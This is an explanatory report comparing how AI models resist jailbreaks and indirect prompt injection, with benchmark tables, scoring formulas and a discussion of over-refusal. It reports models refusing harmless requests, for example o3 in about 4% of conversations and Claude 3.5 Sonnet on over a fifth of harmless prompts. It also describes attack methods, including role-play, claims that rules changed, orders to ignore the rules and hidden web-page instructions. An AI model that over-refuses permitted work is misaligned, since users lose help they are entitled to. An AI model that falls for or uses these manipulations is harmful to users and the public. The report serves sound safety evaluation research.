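# How AI models compare in resisting complex and indirect jailbreak attacks

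## Refusals, jailbreaks and how resistance is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text, and some of what they learn could help people hurt others. Developers therefore train their models to decline dangerous requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input designed to get such help anyway. Researchers inside and outside the AI companies now test many models with the same jailbreaks and compare how often each one complies. The results vary a great deal between models, and they also depend on how the testers attacked, whether they attacked a model alone or a finished product, and what they counted as a success.

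### How a model comes to refuse

Developers add refusal training after a model has learned to write fluent text. They take a large set of requests, use a written content policy to decide which ones the model should turn down, and adjust the model until its replies match those decisions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes the traditional version as training the model either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the request suggests about the user's intent.

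OpenAI used a more elaborate procedure to train o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. An existing model read each request together with the relevant policy, reasoned about it and answered. A judge model, which is a language model that grades replies, filtered out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers without being shown the policy. Next, it used reinforcement learning on further requests, rewarding the model for refusing correctly.

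A model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 the same technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material in two ways. It fully answered the neutral version and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, which grade the reply instead of the request. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, and a cautious partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still describes training models to refuse as the most common approach, but notes a growing line of work on safe replies that explain and offer alternatives.

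A company that runs a model on its own servers can add protections around it, called safeguard layers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. In *HarmBench*, an early shared test suite, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish defences that change the model itself from defences added around an unchanged model. They favour using both, partly because a jailbroken model can encode its answer in a form that an output filter doesn't recognise.

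This is why testing a bare model and testing a product measure different things. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters the developer has published, gets the trained model without the company's filters and can tamper with how it runs. Companies that host their models can add protective layers and usually do, as *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, points out (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). An outside tester who sends prompts to a hosted model may well be attacking the model and its filters together, and a refusal may not show which of them was responsible. *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the networking company Cisco, reports testing base models rather than deployed products with their own instructions and content filters (Conley and Chang, 2026). Systems with such guardrails should hold up better than bare models, according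 to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry benchmarking consortium (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). That seems likely, and it means that a ranking that includes both kinds of system partly reflects differences in their filters.

Categorical refusal is a policy under which a system declines every request in a category its developer has listed, whatever the stated purpose or context. Yuan and colleagues give the example "never answer virology requests", which they call overly conservative, but they argue that if a model is trained only to comply or refuse, the alternative is to risk dangerous output. Under the virology rule, a nursing student who asks how a flu vaccine works is refused just as a would-be bioterrorist is. A developer can enforce such a rule with refusal training, a topic filter, or both, and can also use refusal training for a narrower policy that forbids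 only detailed instructions. A successful jailbreak shows that the enforcement failed, but it doesn't show whether the policy was a good one.

### Disguise, combination, conversation and injection

People call attacks "complex" or "indirect" for several unrelated reasons. To distinguish them with a harmless example, suppose a family tells its AI assistant to keep a birthday present, a bicycle, secret from a girl called Mia.

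If Mia asks what present she is getting, the assistant declines. She might instead ask for a short story about a girl named Mia who unwraps her present. This is a disguised request, because the story hides the same aim. People can also disguise a request by using an unusual format or language, or by splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

She might also write her story request in Spanish and sign it with her grandmother's name. Timm and colleagues call this combination of manipulations a composite attack. They recommend that developers extend their defences to combinations of common attacks, since a system may resist each one alone but fail against several at once.

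Or Mia might ask whether the present needs batteries, then whether it fits under the bed, then whether it has wheels. No single answer reveals much. This is a multi-turn attack, in which the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message. A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one reply.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads while working for someone else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise bicycle reviews, and one of the web pages contains a line, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI system to recommend a particular brand. Whoever wrote the page is the attacker, and the user is the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an outsider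 working against the intent of the user. Jailbreaks mostly aim at content that is dangerous to the public, while injections mostly target a particular person's data, files or email account. A model's good score on one is weak evidence of how well it resists the other.

Attacks of all these kinds can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, so every model receives the same text, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues count an attack as static even if it includes a scripted follow-up to the model's first answer, because the follow-up doesn't depend on that answer. Someone who opens a new chat after every refusal and tries a revised prompt is attacking adaptively, even though each chat has only one turn.

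Adaptive attacks, which are tuned to their target, can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The study did not rank models, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. Still, the result means that a good static score shows only that a model withstood the particular attacks in the test. Static tests do have one advantage for comparing models, because every model faces the same attacks. In adaptive testing, a model can look weaker because the tester worked harder or more cleverly on it.

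### Turning replies into scores

The most common score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that, according to a judge, obtained the harmful help. For N attack prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at a harmful behaviour y, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt xᵢ, and c equals 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in that reply and 0 if not. The sum is the number of successes, and dividing it by N gives the success rate.

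Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which replies count as successful jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues observe that some studies count any reply that avoids an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt, and others require a reply that fulfils the harmful aim. The same replies can therefore produce quite different success rates. Mazeika and colleagues also found that many earlier judges made errors on simple unusual cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a paragraph of unrelated harmless text. Under an older method that searched replies for set phrases, changing the maximum reply length shifted the success rate by up to 30%. The rate also gives every success the same weight, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

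A high success rate may also reflect a model that was unsafe before anyone attacked it. The resilience gap, which MLCommons uses, tries to isolate the effect of the attack:

resilience gap = safe-reply rate on plain prompts − safe-reply rate under attack

Reports should give a model's rates of safe responses to plain and disguised harmful requests alongside the gap between them, because a small gap doesn't mean a model is safe. Suppose one model responds safely to 95% of plain harmful requests and 80% of the same requests in disguise, while another responds safely to 70% and 68%. The second model has a gap of only 2 points, compared with 15 for the first, but it is more dangerous in both conditions. The gap can also be negative, when a model responds safely more often under attack than without one.

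An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread. If 100 attacks are each tried on the same 100 harmful requests and 20% of the attempts succeed, every attack may work on 20 requests, or 20 attacks may work on every request and the other 80 on none. The second case is far worse, because an attacker who finds one of those 20 attacks can keep reusing it. Such an attack is called a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing done with several leading AI companies, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a one-off lapse in which a model says something toxic. The difference matters most for harmful projects that need many exchanges with a model. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. That threshold is a convention,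 and an attack that works 70% of the time would also be very useful to a criminal.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on every measure described so far. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. A milder and more common fault is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill a frozen process and receive a warning about violence. *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, traced it to excessive sensitivity to certain words. Meta's original Llama 2 model often over-refused. Adding a written instruction to be safe reduced unsafe replies but increased over-refusal.

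### How precise a percentage is

Any rate that comes from a limited number of prompts carries sampling error. For a rate p on n independent prompts, the usual 95% half-width, the amount to add and subtract, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In Conley and Chang's study, the lowest single-turn success rate was 2.19% of 2,006 prompts. Using the normal approximation, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 1.6% to 2.8%. If another model scored 2.7% on a test of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many prompts.

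The formula is unreliable when the attack success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, it gives a half-width of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be exactly zero. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use for their counts, would still allow a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

The half-width calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Neither assumption holds very well in this field. Testers often produce thousands of attack prompts by rewriting a few dozen original requests, and a thousand variations on 24 requests provide less information than a thousand unrelated prompts. If the judge misreads a certain style of reply, adding more prompts won't correct the error. The half-width is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

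### From single prompts to public leaderboards

HarmBench, published in February 2024, found that earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack was strongest. It tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours. No attack or defence worked uniformly well, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The models are long out of date, but the format of one prompt and one scored reply influenced much of the later work.

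Two pieces of research challenged that format in 2025. In October, Nasr and colleagues argued that fixed prompt collections make defences look stronger than they are, and supported this with automated searches and an online contest that drew over 500 human attackers. A November report that Conley and Chang worked on found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Conley and Chang extended the method to 15 closed models in May 2026.

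Public rankings have since become more important. Cisco updates its leaderboard on a rolling basis, and in July 2026 FAR.AI launched one that estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. MLCommons used only single prompts in its 2026 benchmark and focused on pairing each attack with a plain version of the same request.

Attitudes to publishing benchmarks have shifted. The HarmBench team released its benchmark for anyone to use. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts to avoid helping attackers, and because developers can train a model on published prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. Only authorised auditors and researchers can inspect the withheld material, so most readers cannot check how difficult the test is.

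## The same written prompts put to many models

The most direct way to compare models is with static attacks, in which testers give every model the same prompts and count the unsafe replies. Anyone who has the prompts can repeat the test on new models. Such comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show large differences between models. They also show how much a model's score depends on which prompts the testers chose.

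### From a plain request to a disguised one

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on harmful requests in six areas, including privacy, crime and hate speech. The models received the requests first plainly and then with five jailbreak methods applied. The published percentages for each area are multiples of 2 for the plain requests and 0.4 for the jailbreak versions, which suggests about 300 plain prompts and 1,500 jailbreak prompts per model.

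Seventeen of the 18 models gave unsafe replies less than 5% of the time when asked plainly. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.2 model optimised for long reasoning. Its rate was 11.67% when asked plainly and 45.33% under attack. The table gives the results for eight of the models, along with a separate test on science questions.

| Model | General requests, plain (% unsafe) | General requests, attacked | Science questions, plain | Science questions, attacked |
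|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 24.77 | 1.64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 26.69 | 6.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.33 | 1.73 | 24.39 | 20.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | 9.60 | 23.94 | 21.80 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33 | 11.07 | 29.20 | 6.44 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33 | 18.00 | 24.27 | 37.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33 | 33.07 | 23.33 | 51.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67 | 45.33 | 23.89 | 55.33 |

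On the general requests, the three Claude models had unsafe-reply rates near zero. The 0.07% for Claude Haiku 4.5 probably represents a single unsafe reply, and the highest rate of the three was 1.93%, for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 looked just as safe as Claude when asked plainly, so a test without attacks would not have shown the difference.

Newer models usually did better than their predecessors. The share of attacks that drew unsafe replies fell from 33.07% to 1.73% in one generation of Google's Flash model, and from 18.00% to 0.73% for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But for Meta's Llama it rose from 4.33% with Llama 3.3 70B to 30.47% with the later Llama 4 Maverick.

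Tong and colleagues see the Speciale result as evidence that strengthening a model's reasoning can make it less safe. The comparison with ordinary V3.2 is suggestive because the two share an architecture. But it is only one pair of models, and DeepSeek may have done less refusal training on Speciale. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 also show that a capable model can resist these particular attacks.

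Maple and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison of eight open-weight systems for MLCommons. They first tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two, favouring prompts that most of the others handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, clear prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, making 264 "seed" prompts. Each of the eight systems received the seeds both plainly and in disguise. The team built 12 attacks from published research and practitioners' reports, but left one out of the analysis because the automated judge could not score it properly.

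Across the eight systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% with it. The resilience gap compares the safe replies:

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

The average gap differed greatly between smaller and larger systems. The three systems with no more than 31 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, so overall the attacks made no measurable difference to them.

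Three small systems are not many to generalise from, and one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, was at a disadvantage. Maple and colleagues had used it to help generate one of the attacks and as one of three models for choosing the most effective attack settings. They warn that its gap may therefore be too high.

Disguising the prompts had the most effect on the kinds of harm that the systems had refused most reliably. Unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. The rates for plain prompts rest on few unsafe replies (1.56% is three of the 192 replies from 24 seeds sent to eight systems), but the rise is too large to be due to chance. Under attack, the rates for all 11 kinds of harm were between about 15% and 23%, so firm refusals of plain questions about weapons gave little extra protection against disguised ones.

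The type of disguise also made a large difference. On average, role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a fixed structure 32.8%. Encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording each produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, hardly more often than plain requests.

### Models that look safer under attack

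Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, three of the larger systems in the MLCommons test, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than they did otherwise. This seems backwards, since the attacks disguise requests to make models less likely to refuse them.

A jailbreak can reduce a model's unsafe replies if the disguise itself triggers refusals. Suppose a model answers 12 out of 100 plain requests unsafely because it fails to recognise them as harmful. All 100 are then wrapped in a well-known jailbreak. The model has learned to refuse requests wrapped this way, so it now refuses 5 of the 12 it used to answer. The wrapping also causes it to answer 2 others unsafely. Its unsafe replies fall from 12 to 9, so its resilience gap is −3 points.

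Maple and colleagues give two other possible explanations. A model may fail to decode a scrambled request and reply with something harmless, or it may give harmful help in a scrambled form that the judge fails to recognise. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for safety. Refusing a known wrapping protects against that wrapping only. Failing to understand a request is a protection that lasts only until a more capable model replaces this one. If the judge missed harmful replies, the system wasn't any safer.

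Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Each system's plain score is based on 264 replies, and at an unsafe rate of 11% the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. Using the same seeds in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that, but a gap of a few points in either direction, such as the 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, is still weak evidence.

The science questions in Tong and colleagues' test show the same reversal on a larger scale. Without an attack, all 13 models gave replies judged unsafe 23% to 29% of the time. Under attack, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 24.77% to 1.64%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rose from 23.89% to 55.33%. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can work as accidental jailbreaks.

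All 13 models scored between 51% and 63% on pharmacy questions, though, and it would be odd for models with such different safety training to fail at nearly the same rate. Most developers are probably content for their models to answer many of the plain questions, and the judge was stricter than the developers. In that case, Claude's low score under attack partly reflects refusals triggered by the attack format rather than the underlying question. It would still be a good result against these five methods, but it wouldn't show that Claude is better at recognising dangerous science.

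### Safety scores and harmless twins

FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, measures both over-refusal and resistance to attack. Experts wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For instance, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of that crime.

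Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular pieces of useful help. Three judge models answer these questions and the majority decides, according to Scale AI's *Fortress*, the public leaderboard for the benchmark. If the answer is yes to two questions out of five, the reply scores 40. A model's risk score is its average over all the prompts. A score of 14 could come from a few complete answers or from many partial ones, so it doesn't mean that 14% of the attacks worked. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses.

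| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

In this comparison, models with lower risk tended to refuse more harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least harmful help but refused more than a fifth of the prompts' harmless counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing and gave harmful help freely. Its over-refusal score of 0.06 is puzzling, because a single refusal among 1,010 prompts would already be 0.1%. The leaderboard's figure of 0.49, or about five refusals, is easier to believe, but the overall comparison is the same with either figure.

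The o1 result shows that the trade-off between risk and over-refusal varies between models. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 had a risk score less than 8 points higher but refused only about a quarter as many harmless questions. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a risk score of 30.41 and refuses 13.16% of the harmless twins. The later Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning switched on, has a lower risk score of 24.76 and refuses only 1.89%. Over-refusal is therefore partly a sign of crude training, and developers can reduce it without making a model easier to exploit.

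Scale AI has kept adding models to its leaderboard. In the September 2026 copy, Meta's Muse Spark has a risk score of 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off, has 20.52. Each score has an error margin of about 3 points, so neither is clearly different from the 19.38 of o1, a 2024 model. The lowest risk score on the list is 8.24. Here again, a company's newer models do not always score better than its older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.01, about three times its predecessor's 12.96.

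The three judges, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models ranked, which is one weakness of the design. Taking the majority verdict limits the influence of any judge that favours its own style of reply, but it can't remove a bias that all three share.

### Changing the language or adding a picture

The tests above used written English or did not compare languages. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) varied the language and the medium while keeping the harmful aim the same. Experienced human attackers wrote 363 scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish. Nine English speakers rated the English replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and nine Mexican Spanish speakers rated the Spanish ones, giving 52,272 ratings in total. Any rating above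 1 counted as a successful attack, so even mildly harmful replies were included.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

Averaged over all four conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant at 11.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 14.7%, Alibaba's Qwen Omni at 33.4% and Mistral's Pixtral Large at 41.2%. Pixtral was the weakest by a wide margin in English, but Qwen Omni was slightly weaker in Spanish. Claude's resistance hardly changed between languages, while GPT-5 was more resistant in Spanish. Adding an image made little difference overall. In English, it clearly mattered only for Pixtral, which was easier to break with text alone.

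Spanish also changed which attacks worked. Role-play was the most effective strategy overall, but its effectiveness fell the most in Spanish. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 45% of their English level, an odds ratio of 0.45. An attack that worked 30% of the time in English, for example, would work about 16% of the time in Spanish. Attacks that relied on a harmful image became more effective in Spanish, with an odds ratio of 1.58.

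Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that relies on English feedback, and argue that images bypass the language-specific part of it. The argument about images is plausible, but the explanation based on English feedback doesn't fit the data well. A model that has learned to recognise role-play tricks only in English should be easier to fool with them in Spanish, yet the role-play attacks worked less well in Spanish. The prompts may simply have lost some persuasive force in translation. Ford and colleagues reply that a general loss of force would have weakened the image attacks too. That is a fair objection to translation as the whole explanation, but pictures don't need translating, so the loss may not have been general. Different people also rated the English and Spanish results, and they may have disagreed more about pictures than about text.

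The choice of scenario affected the outcome more than the choice of model did, which is the most important finding for reading other benchmarks. In the statistical model of the harm ratings, the scenarios had a standard deviation of 1.80 in log-odds, so a scenario one standard deviation more effective than average multiplies the odds of a more harmful rating by about six (e to the power 1.80). Swapping Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Qwen Omni multiplies them by 6.68. The published odds ratios imply a standard deviation of only about 1 between the four models on the same scale, so the variance between scenarios is two to three times the variance between models.

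A model's failure rate, such as 15%, depends largely on the prompts. A benchmark with harder scenarios could double the rate for the same model. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model gets the same scenarios, but the ranking can still change if the scenarios happen to target one model's particular weakness.

### Who wrote the prompts

Identical prompts can still favor some models over others. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings by testing them on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B and keeping those that worked best. Attacks tuned on older or smaller models may be less suited to the newest large ones, which could account for some of the difference they found between larger and smaller models. FORTRESS tried to limit this kind of bias by developing its prompts against a balanced range of leading models.

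In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, using 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each. It reported how well each model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models, which normally reason before answering, were all fairly robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't, were clearly weaker.

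OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored slightly better than Claude, but OpenAI staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from the automatic grader, which had marked some of Claude's more nuanced refusals as harmful replies. The models did differ in which attacks worked on them. The Claude models were most vulnerable when a request was framed as a question about history, while o3 failed mainly on encoded text, a few translations into rare languages and some combined attacks. Claude also resisted requests in some of the rare languages, apparently because it didn't understand them.

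A second test used a harmless secret. OpenAI told each model to tutor students in maths without giving away the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. Far-fetched stories failed against every model, but calm, believable claims of authority worked on most. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did extremely well and beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin, so reasoning isn't a dependable defence against plain persuasion. Sonnet resisted appeals to outside authority and to sympathy but often accepted claims that the rules had changed, while o3 did the reverse.

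*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exchange. Instead of using fixed prompts, an AI agent built on Claude held long simulated conversations with each model, and a Claude model scored the conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when their set-up instructions encouraged it, and the requests usually needed no elaborate disguise. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cooperated too but needed more persuading, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. o3 inappropriately refused harmless requests in about 4% of the conversations, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

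Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI said that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and had hardly adapted its tests to Anthropic's models. One set of conversations used attacks that human testers had developed against OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. Claude did better than o3 on these, as one would expect of a model the attacks weren't designed for. Bowman and colleagues had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. They stressed that their absolute scores are not meaningful, because the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They also ran Claude with extended reasoning off, whereas OpenAI mostly left it on.

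Each company had also relaxed some of its external filters for the other, so the results apply to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT or the Claude app. The firmest conclusion is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse than o3, because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed this. How o3 ranks against the Claude models is much less certain.

### What a fixed set of prompts misses

Attack prompts become less effective once developers have trained models against them, so tests that reuse old prompts usually make models look more resistant than they are. OpenAI found that several well-known older jailbreak styles had largely stopped working by 2025, while a simple change of framing still succeeded. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks they tested, and they suspect that newer models are less susceptible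 to older attacks.

Reusing a test on a later generation of models can also make progress look broader than it is. Ford and colleagues report that attack success fell in three of the four model families since an earlier study with the same scenarios, for example from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5. However, the older figure covers only English, while the newer one averages English and Spanish. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was about 18%, only slightly lower than GPT-4o's. Success with text-only prompts fell from 30.1% to 17.7%, but success with images rose from 8.4% to 18.6%, so any work OpenAI did against text attacks apparently did not carry over to images.

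Fixed prompts also don't account for attackers who try again after a failed attempt. In the tutor test, someone who failed to persuade Sonnet by claiming authority could then have claimed that the rules had changed. A fixed test counts these as one failure and one success, even though one success is enough for the attacker.

Even an attacker who merely works through a list does much better than the average rate suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe replies to 9.60% of the attacks in Tong and colleagues' general test. Suppose that someone tries all five methods on the same request, and that each has that chance of working independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

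1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. The methods probably aren't independent, since some requests are easier to obtain than others. Depending on how the successes overlap, the true share of requests that fall to at least one of the five could be anywhere from about 10% to 48%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same reasoning gives at most about 0.35%.

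## One prompt against a whole conversation

Most models do worse in multi-turn tests than on single prompts, some of them dramatically so, but a few do better.

In a Cisco study published on 27 May 2026, Conley and Chang compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. In these conversations, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

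Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%.

| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
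| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost identical single-turn rates but ranked at opposite ends of the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also had similar single-turn rates, but in multi-turn conversations attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

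Only Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better over a conversation than in a single prompt, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Eight models had multi-turn attack success rates between 7.89% and 16.20%: the five Claude models, Nova 2 Lite, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Mini and Nano each had a rate of about 12%, half that of the full GPT-5.4.

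Averaging the two rates hides much of this. According to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley's launch post for Cisco's public leaderboard, single-turn and multi-turn resistance each count for half of a model's score. By that formula, the rates in the table would give GPT-5.4 a score of 86.3 and Nova 2 Lite 79.0, although multi-turn attacks succeeded three times as often against GPT-5.4 as against Nova 2 Lite.

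### Why the Nova models did better in conversation

The last column of the table may reflect more than the effect of conversation on each model, because the single prompts and the conversations requested different kinds of content. Among single prompts, success was highest for hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). In the conversations, the categories with the highest success included murder and the exploitation of people. A model that readily produces profanity but usually refuses violent requests could therefore do worse on the single prompts than in the conversations, even if conversation itself had no effect. This difference in content may explain part of the Nova result.

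A cleaner comparison tries the same attacks on a model in both formats. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this with an earlier generation of models and found that, on average, the attacks worked 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% as conversations. The gap between formats was larger for individual models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, but a third of the time only the single prompt worked.

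So the Nova reversal has a precedent in another relatively weak model. Less capable models may lose track of a long manipulation, or fail to carry out a harmful task spread over several messages. The low multi-turn rates of GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano fit this explanation. If this is right, the Nova models' resistance in conversation could disappear as Amazon makes them more capable.

Content filters could also produce a reversal like Nova's. Sambamoorthy and colleagues caution that some cloud providers, which they don't name, apply filters that testers cannot switch off, so a result may reflect the provider's filtering as well as the model's own resistance. A filter that checks the whole conversation has more evidence to go on than one that checks a single disguised prompt. Of these explanations, the difference in prompts seems the most likely to matter, because it could also have inflated the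 large increases for Gemini and Grok.

### The model matters more than the strategy

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families: role-play, misleading context, rephrasing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. Average success rates across all 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. But within each family, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points.

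The gaps within the families mostly repeat the overall gap between the most and least vulnerable models. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five families, and its overall rate was 80.41 points above that of Nova 2 Lite. The gaps show that the choice of model matters far more than the choice of strategy, but not that each model has its own weak spot.

Other studies offer some evidence of individual weak spots. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, concludes that different attack families exploit largely separate weaknesses, so a model that resists one may still be open to another. Conley and Chang also saw variation between families in the most resistant models, and recommend that developers publish a separate rate for each family. However, with about 93 attacks per model in each family, a rate of 11% has a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points,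 so small differences between families for a single model mean little.

Attack success rates varied more with what the attacker asked for than with the strategy. With results from all 15 models combined, the rate ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder among categories with at least 50 attacks. Most categories had only five attacks per model, so a single success raised a model's rate in such a category by 20 percentage points.

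### How many independent attacks there were

The difference between categories also affects how precise the main results are. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if all the attacks on a model were independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a success rate of 11.16%, that gives

1.96 × √(0.1116 × 0.8884 / 466) ≈ 0.029

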